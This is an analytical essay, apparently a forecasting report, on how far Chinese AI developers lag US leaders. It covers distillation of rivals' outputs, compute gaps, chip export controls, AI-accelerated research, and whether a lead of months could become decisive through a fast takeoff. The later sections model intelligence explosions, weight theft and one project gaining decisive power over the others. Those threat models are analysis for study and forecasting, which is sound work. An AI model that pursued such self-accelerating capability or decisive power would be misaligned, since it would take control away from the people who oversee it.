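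The practice is not limited to Chinese companies. Sokhansanj cites court testimony by Elon Musk that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally do this to each other. The US complaint is mainly about fake accounts and evasion of access limits. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Kratsios himself has defended what he calls legitimate distillation.

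### What copied outputs can't supply

A model trained on a rival's outputs learns little about subjects on which the rival refuses to answer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a reason for K3's weak cyber results, because Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests. This can't be the whole explanation, since K3 was also weak in mathematics, which those safeguards don't cover. K3.1 Pro also matched Claude Mythos 5 on cyber tests, even though Moonshot says it removed hacking data.

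A follower also needs its own reinforcement learning. A chess student who only studies a grandmaster's games never sees the positions that the student's own mistakes lead to. Similarly, a language model has to practise on its own attempts and learn to recover from its own errors. Training on copied reasoning first helps it solve some problems early on, so it has successes to learn from. After that, progress depends on having hard problems, a reliable way to check the model's attempts and enough compute to generate them.

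Using a rival's model to grade a model's attempts during reinforcement learning would be expensive. Lambert recalls that one final reinforcement-learning run by Thinking Machines involved 20 to 40 million attempts. If checking each one with the strongest closed model cost an average of $1, grading would cost $20–40 million. By comparison, Epoch AI reports that MiniMax's entire research compute budget was $141 million.

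The strongest model often isn't the best teacher. Lambert and Brand describe repeated attempts to improve an open set of reasoning examples that an old model, QwQ-32B, wrote. Researchers replaced QwQ-32B with stronger teachers but got no clear improvement, and nobody fully understands why. Followers may therefore lose less than expected when leaders withhold their newest models.

A student model can still overtake its teacher. Interconnects notes that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and attributes this largely to good distillation from Opus inside Anthropic. But to overtake the leader in general, a follower has to add something of its own.

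Leaders can also make copying harder by hiding reasoning, closing suspicious accounts or releasing their best models only to selected customers. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. These defences are imperfect. Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Hiding the full reasoning also gives only partial protection, since *The Distillation Game* found that student models still learn from summaries.

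### How many months distillation is worth

CNAS explains why nobody has directly measured how copying affects the lag. Researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and they have neither the model nor the data. Benchmark scores can't replace this experiment. If a Chinese model is strong in coding and weak in abstract puzzles, the cause might be copied data or its developer's focus on coding.

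scaling01 looked for a sudden acceleration instead, and found that the fastest Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since roughly August to October 2025. Distillation could explain this, but so could the general advantage of following a known path, heavy training on the kinds of task in the index, or luck. scaling01 doesn't consider it a good estimate.

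Lambert offers the closest thing to a figure. He thinks that when a US company becomes very good at some niche, a Chinese company can use samples of its outputs to get started and "gain a few months on a specific domain". The gain in general capability is presumably smaller, because a follower can't copy every skill at once. Lambert also expects the benefit to shrink as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final ability.

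CNAS believes that Chinese developers depend on distillation much more heavily. It argues that competitive companies are unlikely to go to such trouble for no benefit, and that China's industry for expert-written training data is underdeveloped. The Zyphra researcher replies that Chinese companies copy because it is cheaper than paying human experts, as American companies do, and that they could hire experts themselves. CNAS's first argument shows that distillation is worth the expense, but its effect on the lag could still be small. The second argument is stronger but may be going out of date. Lambert and Brand saw little use of outside data when they visited China in April 2026, but by July they were hearing about new data companies.

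ByteDance's founder barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. ByteDance's progress is weak evidence of how Moonshot or Z.ai would manage without copying, because ByteDance is much richer and has enormous amounts of its own data. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cut-off would be a temporary setback, and that it would hurt the independent companies most.

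Z.ai may be the first example of such a setback. Its GLM-5.5 model missed its planned November release partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, a delay of one or two months. The source attributed a possible further delay into 2027 to new US limits on renting chips abroad.

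## How far computing power limits catching up

Chinese developers have much less compute than the American leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) combined, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI spent even more. Most developers believe that compute largely determines capability, yet Chinese models are only months behind. This is mostly because the frontier's effective compute has been growing more than tenfold a year, so a tenfold gap amounts to less than a year's growth.

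### The size of the gap

Analysts compare different chips by working out how many of Nvidia's H100 chips would do the same work. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has the capacity of 81,000 H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much.

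Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on each building in satellite images to estimate how much heat it can shed, and from that how much power its computers can draw. They then used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips were inside. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older ones. The 90% interval for the total is 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2.

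Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger data centre will grow by 74% to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. But Epoch AI also reports that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continues, the largest site's capacity will more than quadruple over the same period, and Horinger will have about 3% of it.

National totals show a smaller gap than these two sites do. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage over China at nine to one, and Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts it at about seven to one. In April 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15%, a ratio of five to one. That study counted machines by location, and companies often rent machines abroad, so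 the three ratios don't show that the gap has grown.

Having the most compute doesn't guarantee the best model. SpaceX owns Colossus 2, but its best model, Grok 4.6, was 6 points behind the leader on the ECI in August. SpaceX also rents out capacity. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of SpaceX's older site, Colossus 1.

### Why a tenfold gap costs only months

General capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of capability. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is therefore behind by however long frontier compute takes to grow tenfold.

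That doesn't take long. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, collect growth rates for the three things that drive the frontier. Each year the leading developers spend 3.57 times as much on training compute, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation, and better algorithms make each computation worth 2.8 times as much. Multiplied together, effective compute grows 14-fold a year. A tenfold disadvantage then corresponds to

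log(10) / log(14) ≈ 0.87 years, or 10.5 months.

If training on rivals' outputs shrinks the effective disadvantage to 2.5-fold, the same formula gives a lag of about four months. The computing gap between individual companies may also be smaller than tenfold. Parrack puts a leading US company's advantage over its Chinese counterpart at about 3.5-fold, which gives just under six months without accounting for copying. Both estimates are roughly consistent with the lags measured in 2026, most of which are between four and eight months.

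This calculation is rough. The growth rates come mostly from the period before 2023, and the formula assumes that followers get better algorithms as soon as the leaders do and increase their spending just as fast. As a rule of thumb, a follower's lag grows by about three months each time its compute halves relative to the leader's.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI suggests that the lag has stayed so steady because the overall compute gap has probably not changed much either. Ho calls this a weak guess, because there is little data on companies' total compute budgets.

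### The argument that the gap will shrink

Gundlach and colleagues argue that cheap models will eventually be almost as good as expensive ones, because extra compute buys less and less. They measure a model by its loss, a number that shows how badly it predicts the next piece of a text. Loss falls with training compute C according to

L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

No amount of compute removes the 1.7 part of the prediction error, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Halving the rest takes almost 90 times as much compute.

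They then compare a leader whose budget grows 3.57-fold a year with a follower whose budget never grows. Both get better hardware (g_h = 1.4) and better algorithms (g_alg = 2.8), and only the leader gets the growth in investment (g_i = 3.57). After t years the difference in their losses is

A × ((g_alg × g_h)^t × C₀)^(−α) − A × ((g_alg × g_h × g_i)^t × C₀)^(−α),

where A = 1070, α = 0.155 and C₀ is the compute both start with. In the paper's main example each starts with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ operations. That gives both of them a removable loss of 1070 × (10²⁰)^(−0.155) ≈ 0.85.

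| Years | Leader's budget | Follower's removable loss | Leader's removable loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years, when the leader is spending about 70 times as much as the follower. By year 10 the leader is spending 340,000 times as much, but the gap is less than half its peak size.

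But the follower's lag in time never stops growing in this model. It is 2.4 years behind after five years and 4.8 years behind after ten, when it has only as much effective compute as the leader had after 5.2 years. The two developers' AI models converge in loss because the leader's last few years of progress reduced its loss so little. Whether this counts as catching up depends on whether those last improvements matter.

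The large Chinese developers are in a better position than this follower because their budgets aren't fixed. A company that always has a tenth of the leader's compute stays 10.5 months behind, and its removable loss stays 1.43 times the leader's. The difference between the two losses shrinks towards zero as both fall.

People who only want to run a model catch up much sooner than those who want to train one. Gundlach and colleagues use a cautious estimate that the price of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year. When the price falls tenfold, a user can run a model ten times larger for the same money, even though training that larger model efficiently takes about 100 times as much compute. Users can therefore soon afford to run the best model available.

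Their evidence from real models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, the gap between the best model overall and the best one costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had shrunk markedly. When they compared models by size instead, the gap looked constant or even growing, but they call those data inconclusive. MMLU-Pro scores would converge anyway as they neared the top of the scale. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that another tenfold increase in compute now adds only one or two percentage points on that test, with scores levelling off near 95%.

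Gundlach and colleagues also concede that their argument covers only models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. This is a serious limitation, because reinforcement learning can teach a model things that no human wrote down, and developers use it to train the reasoning models behind the frontier's recent acceleration.

### Which measures converge

A year later, the same group at MIT revised the conclusion in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which shows that whether cheap models catch up depends on how one measures capability. The paper calls a measure "meek" if the gap between two developers eventually goes to zero even though one of them increases its compute exponentially faster, and "mighty" if some gap remains permanently.

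Any measure with a maximum is meek, because both developers' scores keep rising towards the maximum and end up close to it. A measure without a maximum is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and few measures that people care about grow that slowly.

Many meek measures have a mighty counterpart based on the same ability:

| Gap closes | Gap remains |
|---|---|
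| Share of test questions answered correctly | Number of nines of reliability (90%, 99%, 99.9%) |
| Error rate on a single step | Length of task completed half the time |
| Share of games won against a fixed opponent | Playing strength, on a scale with no top |

The same lead can shrink when measured by error rate and grow when measured by task length. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute and therefore makes 30% fewer mistakes per step, as the exponent of 0.155 implies. At first the follower goes wrong on 1% of steps and the leader on 0.7%. If a single mistake ruins a task, the longest task that a model completes half the time has about 0.69 / ε steps, where ε is its error rate. The follower manages 69 steps and the leader 99. Later, both make a tenth as many mistakes, so the difference in error rates shrinks from 0.3 percentage points to 0.03. But the follower now manages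 693 steps and the leader 990, so the difference in task length has grown tenfold.

(The example understates how strongly task length depends on compute. If time horizons double every four months, the 10.5 months that a tenfold gap costs correspond to a factor of six.)

Fogelson and colleagues also point out that scales such as the ECI rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute. So while the ratio of leaders' to followers' compute stays the same, the ECI gap should stay roughly constant, as it has for most of the past three years.

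The right measure of a lead depends on the use. A smartphone can now beat any human at chess, so someone who only wants to beat humans has no reason to pay for a stronger program, though someone playing against other programs does. Fogelson and colleagues make the same distinction for software engineers. Engineers who check an agent's work every few hours will eventually find cheap models good enough, while those who want to hand over ever longer projects will keep paying for the best. When only first place counts, as in a bid for a single contract, even a tiny advantage could be decisive.

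Some dangerous capabilities cause harm once they cross a threshold, such as being able to reproduce a known software vulnerability reliably. Followers will eventually cross that threshold, and limits on their compute only delay them. Other dangerous capabilities have no ceiling, such as the number of targets an attacker can hit at once.

None of this helps much in predicting the next few years. A gap that starts at zero has to grow before it can shrink, and Fogelson and colleagues warn that it could keep growing for a long time. Convergence also requires better algorithms to keep reaching followers, so it will take longer if the leaders keep more of their methods secret.

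### Why the compute gap may widen

American companies are building data centres much faster than Chinese companies can. Ho notes that the US data-centre boom is larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme were at their peaks, and he expects leading developers to have sites with millions of chips each. He thinks the US–China gap in capability is unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, but is less sure about the years after that. He quotes Tang Jie, Z.ai's chief executive, who said the gap may be "actually widening". The leaders can also use their extra compute to run AI models that speed up their research.

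Chinese chip production can't make up the difference soon. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to keep their processors busy. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output would be about 1% of Nvidia's. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China produces would raise that only to 11%.

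Chinese developers have therefore relied heavily on renting foreign chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that remote access to foreign data centres gives China the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, and was on course to provide 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times the capacity of Horinger.

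A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by using data centres in third countries, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued it. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or to their foreign subsidiaries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

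The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across all linked data centres. An H100 has roughly 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s, less than 1% of Horinger's computing power. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above that level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

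Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times. The effect of a 12-month interval on its lag depends on how good the later models are. If each is as close to the frontier on its release day as Moonshot's models are now, the average lag would rise by three months because of the longer wait between releases. If each brings only the usual improvement, Moonshot would improve at half the leaders' pace, and its lag would grow by six months every year.

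*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a figure of up to nine months, which is closer to the milder case. A gap of that size would not be new, since China was further behind in May 2024. The rule of thumb above also supports the milder case. By that rule, a company that loses half its compute once should fall about three months further behind. To fall six months further behind every year, it would have to lose three-quarters of its remaining share each year. Moonshot's forecast also assumes a complete cut-off, but it is too early to know how many licences the US government will grant.

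If Fogelson and colleagues are right, the controls delay Chinese developers on any measure with a ceiling and can hold them back indefinitely on measures without one. Even a delay may be useful, for example by giving defenders time to repair software.

### Chips that Chinese developers can still get

Restricted chips have reached China in large numbers despite earlier controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports data showing that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up there. Horinger gets 81,000 H100-equivalents from 170 megawatts. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would supply about 700,000, and probably more, because Nvidia's chips do more work per watt than Huawei's. If the estimate is roughly right, smuggling has given China several times as much compute as its largest known data centres, and the new rule on remote access does little about chips already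 in the country.

Chinese chips are also becoming more useful. Hugging Face, which hosts most of the world's open-weight models, writes in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to be used to train them. According to TechNode, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 was handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash. Running a model is easier than training one because it needs fewer chips working closely together. But when DeepSeek serves customers from Huawei chips, it frees Nvidia chips for training.

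There is less evidence that Chinese chips can train a frontier model. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. If the chips were comparable to the 910C, the cluster would be equivalent to 38,000 H100s, about half of Horinger's compute. That is a lot of compute, but Colossus 2 has about 30 times as much.

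Efficiency may matter more than either. In the figures Gundlach and colleagues use, better hardware and algorithms together almost quadruple what a fixed budget can do each year. A Chinese developer whose supply of compute stopped growing would still improve at about half the leaders' pace, as long as it kept getting better chips and learning of better methods. Export controls restrict the chips but have much less effect on the algorithms, which account for most of the gain in efficiency.

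### Compute for running models

If two developers have equally good models, the one that can run far more copies is more powerful. A developer with a ninth of the chips can run a ninth as many copies at the same speed, or the same number with a ninth of the computation each. The second choice makes the model worse. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scores much lower at the setting that uses the least computation. A shortage of chips can therefore create a gap in capability even when the weights are identical.

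Parrack argues that America's greater computing power gives it a bigger advantage over China than a few months' lead in research. If the two countries' models were equally capable, the United States could put about nine times as many AI workers into its economy and armed forces as China could. It could assign several AI defenders to every Chinese attacker and still outnumber China everywhere else.

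The ratio could be even higher. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9, and China spends half a unit on research. If one American company matches that half unit, the United States has 8.5 units left for running models and China has 0.5, which gives Parrack's ratio of 17 to 1. The ratio falls to 15 to 1 if three American companies each match China's research separately. American compute is also divided among competitors, whereas the Chinese government might be able to pool its companies' chips. Parrack discusses this objection.

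The diminishing returns that help followers in training don't apply here in the same way. Each extra attempt at a single task adds less, because the success rate can't exceed 100%. But a developer with nine times the compute can do nine times as many different tasks. Fogelson and colleagues leave open how much those tasks would earn, which depends on whether there is enough valuable work for all the copies.

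A developer's shortage of computing power only partly limits the use of its open-weight models, because others who download the weights supply their own computers. Moonshot needs its own chips to train Kimi K3.1 Pro and serve its customers, but an American company can run the model on American chips. A shortage of computing power in China therefore restricts what Chinese companies and the Chinese state can do with the model far more than it restricts foreign users, including any who want to misuse it.

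## Whether a lead of months could become decisive

A lead of a few months hasn't yet let any AI developer dominate the others. It could if AI systems sped up AI research so much that a few months contained years of progress. By October 2026, progress at Anthropic had probably become about twice as fast, largely because of AI. At double the pace, each month of lead represents twice as much progress. That is still far from decisive, but outside evaluators saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

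### Bostrom's comparison of lead and takeoff

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the length of a project's lead with the length of the takeoff, the period in which an AI system goes from human-level ability to far beyond it. If the lead is longer than the takeoff, the first project finishes its takeoff before the second begins. Bostrom considers this almost certain in a fast takeoff, which lasts hours to weeks. In a takeoff lasting many years or decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time, with none of them overwhelmingly ahead.

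To see how long leads usually are, Bostrom looked at six races between the United States and the Soviet Union:

| Technology | First to succeed | Rival's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | 4 months |
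| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | 60 months |

Bostrom concludes that leads of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important technologies. Such a lead is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one, so the number of projects that go through a takeoff at the same time would depend mainly on its speed. The lags measured for AI models in 2026, mostly four to eight months, are within this range.

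Six races between the same two superpowers are weak evidence, and Bostrom calls the figures very approximate. The figures also measure how long the follower took to achieve a first success, which is less than the time to parity. The Soviet Union, for example, had tested an atomic bomb by 1949, but its arsenal was still far smaller than the American one.

If takeoff lasts months, the leader may or may not gain a decisive advantage. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts a year and the leader wins after starting six months before its nearest rival. The leader takes nine months to reach the crossover, the point at which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone outside the project does. It reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, while the rival, whose takeoff has overlapped with the leader's for six months, doesn't reach the crossover until month 15.

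In this example, the lead only has to be longer than the three months after the crossover, rather than the full year, for the leader to finish before its rival reaches the crossover. Epoch AI's headline estimate of closed models' lead over open-weight ones is four months, which would be enough, but the eight days between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would be too short.

### The steps from a lead to dominance

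For a lead of months to become decisive, four things have to be true:

1. AI speeds up AI research a great deal.
2. The leader gets the speed-up before its rivals do.
3. Rivals can't copy the results fast enough to keep up.
4. The leader can turn its greater capability into power over them.

People who doubt the conclusion usually accept some of these claims and reject others. An economist may accept the speed-up but expect it to spread. A military analyst may accept that there could be a huge gap in capability but doubt that it would overcome nuclear weapons.

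### What faster progress does to a four-month lag

At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a four-month lag is a gap of 4.7 points, which means the leader can handle tasks roughly twice as long as the follower can. If the pace triples and the follower stays four months behind, the gap grows to 14 points, and the leader can handle tasks about seven times as long.

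If progress were ten times as fast as usual, four months would bring 40 months' worth of progress, or 47 points. That is slightly more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and Claude Fable 5.2.

These figures assume that the lag stays at four months, which depends on when the follower speeds up too. Suppose the leader's pace triples today, with the follower 4.7 points behind. A year later the gap could be any of these:

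| When the follower's pace triples | Score gap after a year | Lag after a year |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time as the leader's | 4.7 points | 1.3 months |
| Four months later | 14 points | 4 months |
| Never | 33 points | 9.3 months |

If followers sped up at the same time as the leader, their lag in months would shrink. A lag that stays constant while progress accelerates therefore doesn't show that they are keeping up.

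### When the speed-up feeds itself

Faster research leads to better AI, which could make research faster still. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined when this could happen. They imagined AI doing all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but each new improvement is harder to find than the last.

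The outcome depends on r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles whenever cumulative research effort doubles. In a simple version of the model, each doubling of efficiency takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the next ones take:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
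| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 | 24 | 48 |

With r at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 21 months, so growth would continue until it hit some limit outside the formula. With r at 0.5, AI still speeds up research at first, but the effect fades.

Eth and Davidson thought the history of AI algorithms suggested that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. They also saw possible ways around two other obstacles, the months it takes to train a new model from scratch and the compute needed for experiments. Davidson and Houlden (2025) add in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that the outcome depends on the size of the initial boost and how far software is from the limits of efficiency.

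Self-feeding growth can turn a small lag into a large gap even if the follower repeats everything the leader did. Bostrom gives a simple model in which outside researchers double an AI's capability every 18 months until the crossover. From then on, capability I grows at the rate

dI/dt = (c + I) × I,

where c is the constant effort from outside and I also stands for the AI's own effort. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability becomes a thousand times greater within 18. A follower on the same curve, four months behind, would compare with the leader as follows (capability at the crossover = 1):

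| Months after the leader's crossover | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 12.5 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 17 | 25 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| 17.9 | 259 | 5.8 | 44 |

For most of the first year and a half, this follower would look like a close competitor. If growth had stayed exponential, the ratio would have remained at 1.2. As Bostrom notes, real growth couldn't follow this curve to the end because computing has physical limits. If the limit came early, say at 12 times the crossover level, the follower would reach it too, about four months after the leader.

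### How much AI sped up research in 2026

*When AI Builds AI*, a report by the research centre CSET, says experts at its July 2025 workshop still disagreed about whether AI-assisted research was the start of rapid acceleration or just better software tools. There is now much better evidence, most of it from one company.

The AI evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Bot Mutiny summarises in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026)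 reports that METR is confident the cause isn't faster growth in training compute.

The estimate is less certain than it looks. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Most of the tasks have clear right answers, unlike much real work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

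AI did not cause all of the acceleration. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that when Claude Mythos Preview came out well above the earlier trend, Anthropic credited human research and said it had interviewed the people involved to confirm this. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than a doubling of the researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study.)

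- Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If the growth of compute hasn't changed, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 because AI's exact contribution is uncertain.
- Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace rises with the square root of labour, so AI must be multiplying the researchers' labour by four to nine.
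- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the multiplier has to keep growing just to sustain the new pace. Cotra's guess for the current value is about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a multiplier of 12. That fits, but METR considers such reports unreliable. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April, used a similar calculation and found that a fourfold speed-up of labour would make progress 1.75 times as fast. Its best guess for the true speed-up at the time was only 1.55. Either AI's contribution rose steeply between April and October, or one of the estimates is wrong.

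The square-root rule also shows how much the supply of compute limits the feedback. For total progress to run at ten times the old pace while compute grew as before, algorithms would have to improve 15 to 19 times as fast. That would require roughly 200 to 360 times as much research labour, even if good ideas never became harder to find. Making researchers ten times as fast would therefore speed up total progress by much less than a factor of ten. If progress ran at twice the old pace, a four-month lag would equal eight months of progress at the old pace, compared with 40 months if it ran ten times as fast.

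The companies' own figures also support this, but they are weaker evidence about overall progress. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Human review of code has become a new bottleneck, an instance of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI made 90% of a research project instantaneous and left the other 10% unchanged, the project would go only ten times as fast.

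Choosing what to work on is the part of AI research that AI has taken over least. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its researchers were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every human working day. Planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output. On tasks of four to eight hours, a human had to step in at least once in over half of the cases where the agents succeeded. OpenAI nevertheless says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", and is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

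Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

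### Who gets the speed-up first

The developer with the best model can use it to assist its own research before anyone else has access. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for three and a half months before the company released a comparable model to the public.

There is little sign so far that a single company is benefiting. METR suggests that the figure across all developers may be lower, at 1.4, because Anthropic's earlier models scored lower than they deserved or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. A more worrying possibility is that other developers have accelerated less. But OpenAI has improved about as fast as Anthropic since April, and it matched Fable 5.2 within about a week. If Anthropic had a large private speed-up, its closest rival should be falling behind by now.

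A company can hire good human researchers without owning many chips, but it needs chips to run AI researchers. Under Cotra's assumption that labour and experiments matter equally, a follower with equally good staff and a tenth of the leader's compute for experiments improves its algorithms about a third as fast as the leader. If AI does all the labour at both companies, the follower also has only a tenth of the labour and improves its algorithms a tenth as fast. After automation, a shortage of compute would therefore slow Chinese developers much more than it has so far, unless they can go on copying.

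### Leaks, trade and theft

The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known case that followers can keep up with a leader, in a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky expected that a single AI able to rewrite itself could improve too quickly for the rest of the world to respond. Hanson replied that AI, like other technologies, would advance through many separate improvements made in different places. He argued that ideas leak and developers buy from one another what they can't invent, so a project that tried to do everything alone would have to out-invent all the others combined.

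Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on the AI 2027 scenario, accepted much of this view but not its conclusion. In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, he argued in 2019 that one project could pull ahead even during gradual growth. His reasons were that a leader can buy or copy other people's innovations while keeping its own secret, and that as technology advances faster, a lead of the same length amounts to a larger technological gap.

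Bostrom also doubts that imitation always helps the follower. A follower close behind the leader can benefit from copying it, but a distant one may not have the equipment or knowledge to use the leader's latest methods. Even a follower that knows about a better approach may need many months to switch to it. And AI systems that do research, unlike human researchers, don't leave for a rival and take their knowledge with them.

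The record up to late 2026 favours Hanson. Followers reproduced reasoning models within months, and training on leaders' outputs has probably shortened the lag in some skills. But secrecy may be growing. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's report removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and it also kept the details of the advance behind Mythos Preview secret. OpenAI had a public model of about the same estimated capability 58 days after Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview, so keeping those details secret didn't give Anthropic a long lead.

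Theft could close a gap faster than imitation can. Ord (2022) describes Soviet spying on the American and British atomic bomb projects as a dramatic success. Even so, the Soviet Union took four years after the first American test to test its own bomb, because it still had to produce the fissile material and build the weapon. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough servers to run it.

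A single theft wouldn't keep a follower level with the leader, however. If the leader was improving at ten times the usual pace, two months after the theft it would have made what would normally be 20 months of progress beyond the stolen weights. The thief could use them to speed up its own research, but with a tenth of the leader's compute it would run a tenth as many copies. To stay close, it would have to keep stealing from a company that had presumably tightened its security after the first theft.

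### From capability to power

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, states as fact that whoever leads on superintelligence "will have a decisive military advantage". Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would advance every military technology at once, so a rival couldn't make up for trailing in one field by leading in others.

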